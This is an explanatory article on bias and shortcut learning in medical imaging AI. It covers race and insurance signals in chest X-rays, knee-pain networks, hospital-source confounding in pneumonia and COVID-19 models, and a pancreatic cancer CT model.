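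The results show that the information is highly redundant, since a network that cannot use one cue can learn another, though any single network may not use all of them. This case is harder for an overseer than predicting sex from retinal images, where Delavari's team found a few measurable differences that people could learn. Gichoya and colleagues found no structure to measure or teach, and no region that a developer could cut out to remove the signal.

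### What a radiologist's review can miss

Gichoya and colleagues concluded that "human oversight of AI models is of limited use" against this problem. Suppose a model misses more collapsed lungs in Black patients than in White patients. A radiologist who checks an X-ray may notice the collapsed lung and correct the error. But she cannot see that the errors are concentrated in one group, because she cannot see race in the image and is not usually given the patient's race. If the hospital uses the model to decide which X-rays she reads first, she may also notice the collapsed lung too late to help.

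*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether radiologists can identify race from chest X-rays. Three specialists, each with more than ten years' experience, did only slightly better than guessing on 480 X-rays. A simple classifier that used the internal state of CheXzero, a diagnostic model, identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. The radiologists had no practice with feedback, so the experiment does not show that people could never learn the task. On a separate set of 666 X-rays, rates of missed disease differed more between groups for CheXzero than for radiologists, despite radiologists' difficulty identifying race.

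The concern about missed disease came from Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They used 707,626 images to train networks to recognise X-rays with no disease, and counted how often the networks called ill patients healthy, an error known as underdiagnosis. In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis was more common for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often more common still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the networks leaned towards calling them healthy rather than just being less accurate for them.

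Gichoya and colleagues say that models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race to produce different outcomes. Their experiments showed that networks can learn to predict race, but did not test whether this ability leads to different outcomes. Seyyed-Kalantari's team showed that diagnostic networks make unequal errors, but did not establish that recognising race causes them. Gichoya and colleagues' conclusion about human oversight applies only to case-by-case review. Someone with a list of the model's errors and the patients' recorded race could find the unequal errors without seeing race in any image.

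### Grey levels and machine settings

Later work has explained part of the signal. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each of 298,827 X-rays to the share of pixels at each of 255 grey levels, discarding the pixels' positions. From these shares alone, their best model distinguished Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.77.

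Some of that score probably comes from recognising which collection an image came from. The AUC was 0.60 within MIMIC-CXR and 0.66 within the other collections combined, and it reached 0.77 only when the researchers pooled them all. Black patients account for about 18% of the images in MIMIC-CXR and 40% of the rest, so knowing whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would by itself give an AUC of about 0.63. Grey levels carry some information about race, but less than one would infer from the pooled AUC. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that grey levels still reflect body build.

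Another partial explanation is the way staff take the X-ray. The beam can pass from back to front, usually while the patient stands, or from front to back, often at the bedside of someone too ill to stand. Lotter found in 2024 that technical factors such as this direction, called the view, contribute substantially to race prediction, according to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026). Lotter then chose a separate cut-off for each view, which reduced the difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups, according to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026).

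Suppose a model gives bedside X-rays higher disease scores because bedside patients tend to be sicker. With one cut-off for all images, it will miss more disease on standing X-rays. A racial group that has more standing X-rays will have more missed disease, even if the model doesn't use race. Separate cut-offs for bedside and standing X-rays correct for this, and nobody has to identify the pattern that reveals race.

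Machine settings cannot fully explain how models predict race from X-rays. When Burns and colleagues used whole images from a single scanner model, with fixed voltage and a narrow range of exposure, the AUC for race was still 0.99. This result counts against *RadDiff* (2026), which used software to describe in words how sets of X-rays differ and concluded that race prediction depends largely on non-biological confounders. The X-ray view does not explain all the unequal errors either. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of different races within the same hospital and view, 102 of 117 models still showed significant differences in false alarms.

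### Insurance type from normal X-rays

Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) studied another social fact that radiologists do not expect to find in an image. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, they trained networks to predict whether a patient had private or public insurance (Medicaid or Medicare). Americans over 65 generally qualify for Medicare whatever their income, so the researchers included only younger patients, for whom insurance type roughly indicates wealth. They also excluded X-rays with a reported abnormality or a medical device, leaving 36,255 images from MIMIC-CXR and 6,261 from CheXpert.

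The best of three network designs predicted insurance type with an AUC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. When the researchers assigned the insurance labels at random, all three designs did no better than guessing. Models that used only age, race and sex reached at most 0.59, so these traits do not seem to account for the whole result. The best design also scored 0.70 when trained only on White patients from MIMIC-CXR, and 0.65 when trained on the much smaller group of White patients from CheXpert.

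The researchers controlled for age only coarsely, dividing patients into three bands, one of which ran from 50 to 64. A network that can estimate age more precisely could use age differences within a band. The researchers did not control for body mass index.

As with race, the signal for insurance type was spread over the image. The model design used in the cropping tests had an AUC of 0.67 on whole X-rays, 0.65 to 0.67 when any one ninth was missing, and 0.59 to 0.64 when only one ninth remained. The upper two-thirds of the chest contained somewhat more information.

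Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Poverty may leave physical traces in the bones, blood vessels or soft tissue, through nutrition, stress and untreated illness. Alternatively, people with different insurance may be X-rayed in different hospitals or departments, or on different machines, which would make the signal an artefact of how they receive care. The researchers lean towards physical traces because their best result came from MIMIC-CXR, whose images all come from one hospital. But one hospital has many departments and machines, and the researchers did not separate the two X-ray views it takes. They also attribute the lower score on CheXpert to its fewer and smaller images, which would explain the difference between the collections without physical traces.

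People under 65 usually qualify for Medicare because of a long-term disability or kidney failure, so the publicly insured group probably included more people with chronic illness. An X-ray with no reported abnormality could still show slight effects of such an illness. A more informative test would match patients for body build and long-term illness, then compare X-rays taken on the same machine, in the same department and from the same view.

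The two explanations call for different responses. If the network detects chronic illness, removing the signal could discard medical information. If it detects a trace of the department, the signal is a shortcut that could fail when the hospital reorganises. Chen and colleagues did not test whether diagnostic models use either signal.

### Encoding versus use

A diagnostic model may contain information that has no effect on its diagnoses. Suppose its internal state consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and its disease score is 2*a* + 0*b*. If *b* tends to be higher in Black patients, another classifier can predict race from *b*. The model encodes race but doesn't use that information, because changing *b* never changes the disease score.

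Researchers test whether a diagnostic network encodes race by freezing the network, passing X-rays through it, and training a simple classifier to predict race from the numbers in one of its last layers. *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of Gichoya's study, reports an AUC of 0.86 for predicting race from a network trained to detect disease. The network may not have learned about race in order to diagnose, however. Sutariya and Petersen describe earlier work by Glocker in which diagnostic networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs.

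Testing whether a model uses the racial pattern in an X-ray is harder. As with vessel length in the retina, the direct test would be to alter only that pattern, but nobody has isolated it well enough to do so. Researchers have therefore relied on indirect evidence and reached different conclusions.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, varying the training method, its settings and the condition to detect. They measured how well each model's internal state predicted race, sex and age, and how much its rate of missed disease differed between groups, which they call the fairness gap. Among models with reasonable accuracy, those that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. The correlation (1 is perfect) was 0.71 for race in models that detect fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age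 in models that recognise X-rays with no disease.

This correlation would be expected if the models used demographic information as a shortcut, but it could have another cause. Some training settings may lead a network to retain more information of every kind and also make its errors more uneven. Differences in age and illness between the groups can also produce a gap even if the model doesn't use race. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode an attribute without using it.

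Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, instead identified the main directions along which a model's internal state varies from one X-ray to another. In a diagnostic model, these directions largely reflect disease. If patients of different races also differ along them, race may be mixed into the diagnosis. They first resampled the patients so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease.

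In a general-purpose chest X-ray model, ten of twelve comparisons by sex or race showed a significant difference. In a network trained for specific diseases, only four did, and none of those was between men and women. Diagnostic classifiers that used the general-purpose model also performed worse for some groups. For fluid around the lungs, a score combining sensitivity and specificity was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary of his other work, Glocker found that many differences in underdiagnosis disappeared after he accounted for age, sex and disease, and that diagnostic models used race only slightly, if at all.

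The two sets of results are compatible. Yang's team compared many models without balancing the patient groups, while Glocker's team examined a few models on balanced groups. Together, the results suggest that models vary in their use of race, and that some apparent use comes from differences between the patients. Neither method can show that a given diagnosis would have been different without the racial pattern.

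### Removing the signal

An overseer who suspects that a model uses race could ask the developer to remove that information from the X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen tried three simple ways of altering the images. Masking blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping cut the image down to a rectangle around the lungs. CLAHE evened out the contrast in small areas. They trained diagnostic networks on altered images from MIMIC-CXR and tested them on that dataset and on 51,627 images from CheXpert. The table gives the CheXpert results. The "racial gap" is the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups.

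| Method | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| CLAHE | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which barely harmed diagnostic performance but made race only slightly harder to predict, and only on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUC for race was 0.641 with cropping and 0.639 without it, and the racial gap was slightly larger with cropping. The race classifiers were trained on MIMIC-CXR, so their lower scores on CheXpert may mean only that the cues they had learned were less useful there, and the images could still contain information about race.

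The racial gap also did not vary with the amount of racial information. Masking reduced that information the most but left the gap unchanged and made diagnosis worse. Evening out the contrast left the information unchanged but slightly narrowed the gap. With only four methods and small differences, this is weak evidence about what causes the gap, but it shows that a lower AUC for race does not guarantee more equal diagnoses.

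All the AUCs for race in the table are far below the 0.97 or so that Gichoya's team reached by training networks to predict race directly. This may be partly because Sutariya and Petersen took precautions. They used only frontal X-rays, kept one per patient, and applied data augmentation, which means randomly rotating or flipping images during training so that a network cannot rely on incidental details. They cite a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues in which augmentation substantially reduced the potential for demographic shortcuts.

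Developers can also change the training objective. In adversarial training, one of the methods Yang and colleagues tested, a second network tries to predict race from the diagnostic network's internal state. The diagnostic network learns to minimise

*disease error − λ × race-prediction error*,

where λ sets how much weight the second term has. It is rewarded for diagnosing correctly while making the other network fail. A different approach gives more weight in training to groups for which the model does badly, and does not try to remove any information.

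Both approaches worked well at the original hospital. In models that detect an enlarged heart, for example, ordinary training left a gap of about 20 percentage points in the rate of missed disease between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. The better methods closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC. But in models that recognise X-rays with no disease, smaller gaps in underdiagnosis went with larger differences between groups in calibration, which is the match between predicted and actual risk. When a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the disease.

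The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of condition and patient attribute. Models with a high AUC in Boston also had a high AUC elsewhere, but in five combinations the models that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. In one example, a model trained at Stanford called ill men and ill women healthy at nearly the same rate there. In Boston the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, so the model missed disease more often in women.

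Removing demographic information still helped at other hospitals. Across 42 tests there, models that encoded the least of it had smaller gaps on average than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston, and adversarial training gave the best results of the methods tested. The reported p-value for the first comparison, below 10⁻⁹³, is smaller than 42 tests could produce. It seems to come from counting repeated resamples of the same data as new evidence, so the advantage is less certain than the p-value suggests. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes the advantage of adversarial training at new hospitals as slight.

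Removing demographic information is not always desirable either. Yang and colleagues point out that sex causes real differences in breast cancer risk, so a model should give it the weight its actual effect justifies.

### Comparing errors between groups

Gichoya and colleagues recommend that developers check performance by race, sex and age, and that image datasets include self-reported race to make the check by race possible. Such an audit measures the harm directly, even if nobody can determine whether the model uses race.

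An audit can also show what kind of correction a model needs. Suppose three healthy patients in one group score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and two ill patients score 0.6 and 0.8. In another group, every score is 0.15 higher. The AUC is 1.0 in both groups. But with a shared cut-off of 0.6, the model flags no healthy patients in the first group and one of the three in the second. Changing the cut-off would correct this, whereas a difference in AUC would require a better model.

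Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models for racial differences in AUC and false-alarm rates. No model had a statistically significant difference in AUC at either of the two hospitals that recorded race, but false-alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford. In the typical model, the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest false-alarm rates was 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding in Boston and 6 per 100 at Stanford. Pretraining networks on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group did not remove the pattern.

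The study does not prove that the models rank patients equally well in every group, because its tests could typically have missed AUC differences of up to about 0.08 in Boston and 0.07 at Stanford. It also does not show why scores are higher in some groups. A model that added a fixed amount to the score based on race would produce this pattern, but so would differences in illness that the labels do not record.

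The choice of comparison groups can change the result of an audit. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from the two hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUC, compared with none at either hospital alone. All the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. Age caused a similar problem when the researchers compared insurance types, because Medicare patients are much older than the others. Differences in AUC by insurance type were significant in 59 models but disappeared when the researchers compared patients of similar age.

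When an audit finds that scores differ between groups, developers can set a separate cut-off for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that small groups provide too little data to set one reliably, and that the number of cut-offs multiplies when developers combine race with sex, age and insurance. People can also describe their own race differently in different circumstances. Lotter's cut-offs for each X-ray view avoid some of these problems because the machine records the view, but they can correct only the part of the difference that comes from the view.

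A hospital that buys a model learns more from an audit on its own patients than from the developer's assurance that the model is fair. Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers on Yang's study, gave the same advice in Trafton's article: "thoroughly evaluate any external models on your own data". Removal can still be worth trying first, particularly with methods such as cropping that reduce accuracy only slightly, as long as the developer judges it by the errors that remain and not by how well the model hides race.

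An audit also depends on accurate labels. Software extracted most of the labels in these X-ray collections from radiologists' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that both the software and the radiologists may be less accurate for some groups. If radiologists have missed a disease more often in Black patients, a model that repeats their mistakes will appear correct. Scoring the model against a later test result or, for knee X-rays, the patient's own report of pain could avoid this.

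## Knee X-rays that predict pain, beer and beans

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, looking for signs such as bony spurs and a narrowed space between the bones. The grade is a poor guide to pain, since some people with a low grade are in severe pain and some with obvious damage feel none. Black Americans also report more knee pain than white Americans with the same grade, a gap that researchers had usually attributed to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

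In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues tested a different explanation, that X-rays show damage the grade leaves out. They trained a network to predict each patient's reported pain instead of the radiologist's grade. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Participants had X-rays and answered questions about pain at up to five visits over four years. The team used data from 4,172 patients, 2,877 to develop the network and 1,295 to test it.

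The network's predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in reported pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Neither is much use for estimating a particular patient's pain. But the network accounted for far more of the difference in pain between Black patients and others than the grade did.

### Calculating the share of the racial gap

The pain questionnaire gives a score on a 100-point scale. Black patients averaged 10.6 points worse than the other patients, almost all of whom were white. To find out how much of this gap the state of the knee could account for, the researchers fitted the equation

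*pain = a + b × Black + c × severity*,

where *Black* is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. The number *b* is the gap in pain between Black patients and others whose knees are equally severe. The share of the gap explained is the fall in *b* after the researchers add severity to the equation, divided by the original 10.6.

| Measure of severity | Remaining gap | Share explained | Uncertainty range |
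|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – | – |
| Radiologist's grade | 9.7 | 9% | 3% to 16% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% | 33% to 56% |

The network also explained more than the grade of the gaps by income (32% against 16%) and education (30% against 8%).

Networks can predict race from X-rays of the chest and hand, so this one may have recognised race in the knee and predicted more pain for Black patients. But a score that did only this would not shrink the gap. In the equation, the gap shrinks by *c* times the difference in average severity between the groups, and *c* depends on how well severity predicts pain among patients of the same race, so *c* would be zero for a score that contained only race. This network still predicted pain well after the researchers accounted for race, income and education.

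A score that reflects both real damage and race could still inflate the result. If *c* is about 1 because the score partly measures damage, and recognising race adds 2 points to every Black patient's score, the gap shrinks by 2 points for a reason unrelated to damage.

In one experiment that helps to limit this possibility, the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn to associate race with pain. This version reduced the racial gap by about 20%, which is 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on the same number of patients from all groups reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. Pierson and colleagues conclude that diverse training data help a network learn features that matter for underserved patients. Recognising race could also account for some of the difference, and the experiment cannot separate the two. It is therefore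 safer to say that the X-rays explain about a fifth of the gap, and perhaps as much as 43%.

### Beer and refried beans

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, used knee X-rays from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether people drank beer or ate refried beans. They trained networks on more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. They used ResNet-18, the same standard network design as Pierson's team. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUCs as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

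The researchers did not attribute the results to chance or conclude that eating beans affects the knee. People's diets vary with who they are and where they live, and an X-ray contains traces of both. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that a network could identify which clinic an Osteoarthritis Initiative X-ray came from with over 95% accuracy. Patients and their outcomes also differed considerably between clinics. If people at one clinic eat more beans, recognising the clinic helps a network predict who eats them.

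Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* mentions differences in X-ray equipment and clinic markers among the cues the networks used. The researchers tried to remove such information, with only marginal success. When they prevented a network from using one cue, it learned another it had previously ignored. The networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken.

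These results show what information the networks could have used but don't establish that they used it, a caveat that Health Imaging quotes from the researchers. The networks may also have relied on features of the patient's body. Men on average drink more beer than women and have larger knees, so a network that recognised sex could predict beer drinking better than chance without any information about the clinic.

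### Why believe the pain signal?

Any reason to trust the pain network more than the beer network has to come from checks other than accuracy. If the scores follow bell curves, a prediction that accounts for 16% of the variation in pain has an AUC of about 0.68 for severe pain, which is lower than the AUC for beer.

| Check | Pain | Beer and beans |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible cause visible in the knee | Yes | None known |
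| Prediction survives accounting for the clinic | Yes | Largely, it seems |
| Prediction survives accounting for the machine's maker | Not tested | Largely, it seems |
| Works at a clinic left out of training | Yes | No test described |
| Works among similar patients | Yes | No test described |
| Method finds nothing when labels are absurd | Not tested | Failed |

Damage to a joint can cause pain and can show on an X-ray, so a better measure of damage should predict pain better. Nobody knows of a comparable link between beans and knees, so it is reasonable to demand more evidence for the bean prediction. But causal stories are easy to invent. Someone defending the beer result could argue that beer drinkers put on weight, which wears out their knees. Pierson and colleagues had a plausible cause for the kind of signal they were looking for, but they could not say which features their network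 used, so that cause may not explain the signal they found.

Pierson's team checked whether the score still predicted pain among patients from the same clinic. Before any adjustment, patients whose predicted pain was one point worse reported 0.94 points more pain on average. This figure fell only to 0.77 after the team adjusted for the clinic, the visit, age, sex, weight, past injuries, smoking, drinking and several other factors. But passing this check is not strong evidence, because researchers can adjust only for factors they have thought of and recorded, and the beer and bean predictions also seem to have largely survived the removal of information about clinics and manufacturers.

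Leaving out a clinic is a better check because nobody has to identify the cue. Pierson and colleagues trained networks on four of the study's five clinics, tested each one on the fifth, and repeated this for every clinic. On average, the predictions explained 13% of the variation in pain, compared with 14% for the original network and 10% for the grade. They explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. A network that had only learned which clinic's patients were in more pain could not have achieved these results. But all five clinics took part in the same study, so the test is weaker than external validation on ordinary hospital X-rays. The researchers say their findings need validation in independent populations.

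Neither Dartmouth Health nor Health Imaging describes testing the beer and bean networks at another clinic. The bean network might well fail such a test. The beer network might pass if it relied on sex, because men tend to drink more beer wherever they live. Testing at another clinic can expose reliance on cues from the original clinic, but not on a patient trait that is a confounder at both.

Testing within groups of similar patients helps with the second problem. The pain network predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients and other patients, richer and poorer patients, and patients with more and less education, as well as within each of four weight bands. For beer, the equivalent test would compare men of similar age and weight.

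Beer and beans also serve as negative controls, tests in which a sound method should find nothing. Delavari's team used shuffled labels as a negative control for the retina, and Chen's team did the same for insurance type. Shuffling can reveal mistakes in the method, such as putting the same patient in the training and test sets, but it breaks every link between image and label, including any link through the clinic. The beer and beans labels keep such links, so a network can do no better than guessing on shuffled labels and still predict who eats beans.

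Pierson and colleagues did not test absurd labels. A useful experiment would apply to the beer and bean predictions every check that the pain prediction passed. If beans were no longer predictable at a new clinic or among similar patients, the checks would be good at exposing shortcuts, and the pain result would be more credible. If beans remained predictable, passing those checks would be weaker evidence for the pain result.

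Heat maps do little to show whether a model is using the right feature. Those made by Pierson's team showed that its network responded mainly to the joint of the correct knee, as one would hope. But *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) points out that Hill's bean network also had heat maps, which were spurious. A map can even highlight the right area when the model is using the wrong feature there, as *Mask of Truth* (2025) found for eye photographs.

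Following the patients over time provides better evidence. Among people who reported the same pain at the start, those whose score was worse by one standard deviation had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. A worse score also predicted that the radiologist's grade would worsen, although the effect was small. Poverty or another confounder could also affect future pain, but it is less likely to explain why the knee deteriorated. There is therefore more reason to believe that the pain network detects something in the knee than that the beer network does, but not yet enough to treat its score as a measure of damage that surgeons can act on.

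### Models that recognised the source of an X-ray

The pneumonia classifier that could identify hospitals by their metal tokens shows how much a model can gain from information about where an image came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A classifier trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on other patients from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

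Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, compared with only 1.2% of those from NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about nine in ten of the test images with pneumonia, but only two in ten of those without it. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH one, gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each.

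Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from doesn't help a classifier tell which patients within that hospital have pneumonia. When patients were compared only with others from the same hospital, the pneumonia classifier's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It did no worse in Indiana, so the pooled AUC of 0.931 had overstated its ability to detect pneumonia. Splitting the internal results by hospital would have revealed this without any data from Indiana.

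Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the inflated score. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at those hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
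| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not help predict the disease, the classifier did equally well in both tests. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the classifier did at the original hospitals, but it did not improve in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the apparent decline there could partly be chance, but the rise at the original hospitals is too large to be explained that way. This is stronger evidence that a model uses a feature than the studies of race could provide, because the researchers could directly change the link between hospital and disease.

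Training and testing at a single hospital does not solve the problem. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 X-rays from portable machines at Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed. Anyone could see this difference, but the researchers noticed it only when they looked through the images themselves.

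Early COVID-19 models had a more extreme version of the same problem. Developers often took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another. No statistical adjustment can then separate the disease from the source, because neither collection contains both kinds of patient. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) recreated typical published models and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where they worked, reported that accuracy fell by half, which could be little better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

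The researchers swapped the written text between pairs of X-rays, one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative, to identify the shortcuts. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the swaps affected the models' performance. The researchers also trained models on images from a single region, expecting less confounding, but performance still dropped by a similar amount on outside data.

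### Changes in testing

DeGrave and colleagues recommended that every hospital in a study contribute patients both with and without the disease, that clinicians help identify likely confounders, and that developers audit models before using them elsewhere. Few COVID-19 studies had met even the basic requirement of external validation. *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found external validation in seven of 23 imaging studies, and in only one of the 11 that used chest X-rays. Many of those studies probably came too early to follow the advice.

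Some later studies were much more demanding. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) describes models trained on a British collection and tested on patients from an independent hospital in Leeds and another in Spain. The researchers also relabelled some Leeds patients so that other kinds of pneumonia counted as positive. Comparing results under the different labels let them examine whether a model had learned to recognise COVID-19 or pneumonia in general.

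Researchers have also built tools that test for shortcuts directly. *RoentMod* (2026) describes software that adds signs of one disease to an otherwise normal chest X-ray. When its developers tested existing models on these edited X-rays, the predicted probability of other diseases often rose too. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) combines several methods for finding shortcuts in a model's internal state. Its developers cite a case in which the scanner's identity perfectly predicted hip fracture labels.

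No single test is enough to rule out shortcuts. *Mask of Truth* describes networks tested on images with different parts covered. For chest X-rays, the AUCs gave strong evidence of shortcuts. For glaucoma, an eye disease, they showed no sign of any, although the researchers warn that shortcuts can be hidden in such cases.

### Expert labels and outcome labels

As a check on its methods, Pierson's team also trained its network to copy the radiologists' grades, as many other developers have done. The network captured 87% of the variation in the grades, compared with 16% of the variation in pain when it was trained to predict pain. But even a perfect copy of the grades would explain only 9% of the racial gap in pain, because the grades leave out some of the damage. Doctors developed the grading scale decades ago in white British populations, so it may omit causes of pain that matter more in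 other groups.

Expert labels are also inconsistent. *Artificial Intelligence Model Assists Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis via Determination of K-L Grade* (2025) cites a study in which the same reader's repeated grades had a reliability of 0.67 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

A network trained on outcomes can predict them better than experts' assessments do. When Pierson and colleagues used both the grade and the network's score to predict pain, the grade did not significantly improve the prediction. The network's advantage did not come simply from its finer scale. When they sorted its scores into five categories of the same sizes as the five grades, the scores still accounted for 15% of the variation in pain, and only 49% of knees fell in the same category that radiologists had given them. In the patients who also had MRI scans, the network's X-ray score accounted for 20% of the variation,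 while radiologists' findings on the more detailed scans accounted for 14%.

But predictions of pain are harder to check than grades. Two radiologists who disagree about a grade can look at the image together and argue about a bony spur, but they can't settle a disagreement about predicted pain this way. Asking the patient doesn't settle it either, because a patient may report more pain than the network predicts if the network is wrong, or if stress or poor sleep is making the pain worse. A doctor should not treat a low score as evidence that a patient is exaggerating.

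An outcome can also reflect unequal treatment. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the odds of having knee surgery were 22% lower for Black patients than for others. If developers used surgery as the label for severe arthritis, a network could learn to give lower scores to patients who had less access to surgery. Using reported pain as the label avoids this problem, but reported pain also reflects causes outside the knee.

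Expert labels don't prevent shortcuts either. Zech's pneumonia labels came from radiologists' reports, and the labelling rules differed between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, software counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. This probably widened the difference in pneumonia rates that the classifier relied on.

Developers can combine the two kinds of label. Pierson's team trained its network mainly on pain, but also on 19 measures that radiologists had recorded, to encourage it to learn medically relevant features. Those measures accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's scores, yet adjusting for them did not weaken the link between the scores and pain. The scores therefore contained information about pain that the measures did not capture. A stricter design, called a concept bottleneck, limits a network to findings that a doctor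 can check, but that limit could exclude the extra information.

The value of the extra information depends on what doctors do with it. Surgeons are more likely to replace a painful knee if its X-ray looks badly damaged. If they considered replacing only knees with severe pain and a high X-ray grade, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify. If they used the network's score instead of the grade, while counting the same total number of knees as severe, 22% would. Pierson and colleagues call this analysis speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit.

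They suggest showing doctors the score beside a heat map of the knee. But before acting on the score, surgeons need evidence from patients with a high score and a low grade, comparing the pain of those who have surgery with that of similar patients who do not.

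## Pancreatic cancer flagged in CT scans read as normal

Reported knee pain is hard to score a model against because much of it has causes outside the knee. A pancreatic cancer diagnosis is more reliable because it normally rests on a tissue sample. In April 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, published a study in the journal Gut that used such diagnoses to test a model called REDMOD. They tested whether the model could distinguish CT scans of people later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer, which radiologists had read as normal, from scans of people who stayed free of the disease.

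An early warning could be valuable because pancreatic cancer rarely causes symptoms until it has spread. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026) reports that more than 85% of patients are diagnosed after the cancer has spread, and that fewer than 15% of them survive for five years.

According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, the researchers had scans from 219 people later diagnosed with the most common form of pancreatic cancer. Of these, 87 were diagnosed 3 to 12 months after the scan, 76 one to two years after it, and the other 56 up to about three years after it. The controls were 1,243 people who had not developed the disease within three years, matched by age, sex and scan date. *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection* (Hall, 2026) reports that the team trained REDMOD on scans from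 156 of the cancer patients and 813 of the controls, and tested it on scans from the other 63 patients and 430 controls.

### Measuring the texture of the pancreas

Software outlines the pancreas on the scan and then computes 40 numbers that describe it, an approach known as radiomics. Most measure texture, which depends on how light and dark pixels are arranged. Four light and four dark pixels have the same average brightness whether they alternate or sit in two blocks, but neighbouring pixels differ far more often when they alternate.

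The researchers took 90% of their measures from filtered copies of the scan, which bring out patterns of a particular size or changes in brightness. These gave an AUC 8% higher than measures from the unfiltered scan. The model combines the 40 measures into one risk score for the whole gland, because nobody could mark a tumour's position on a scan that did not show one.

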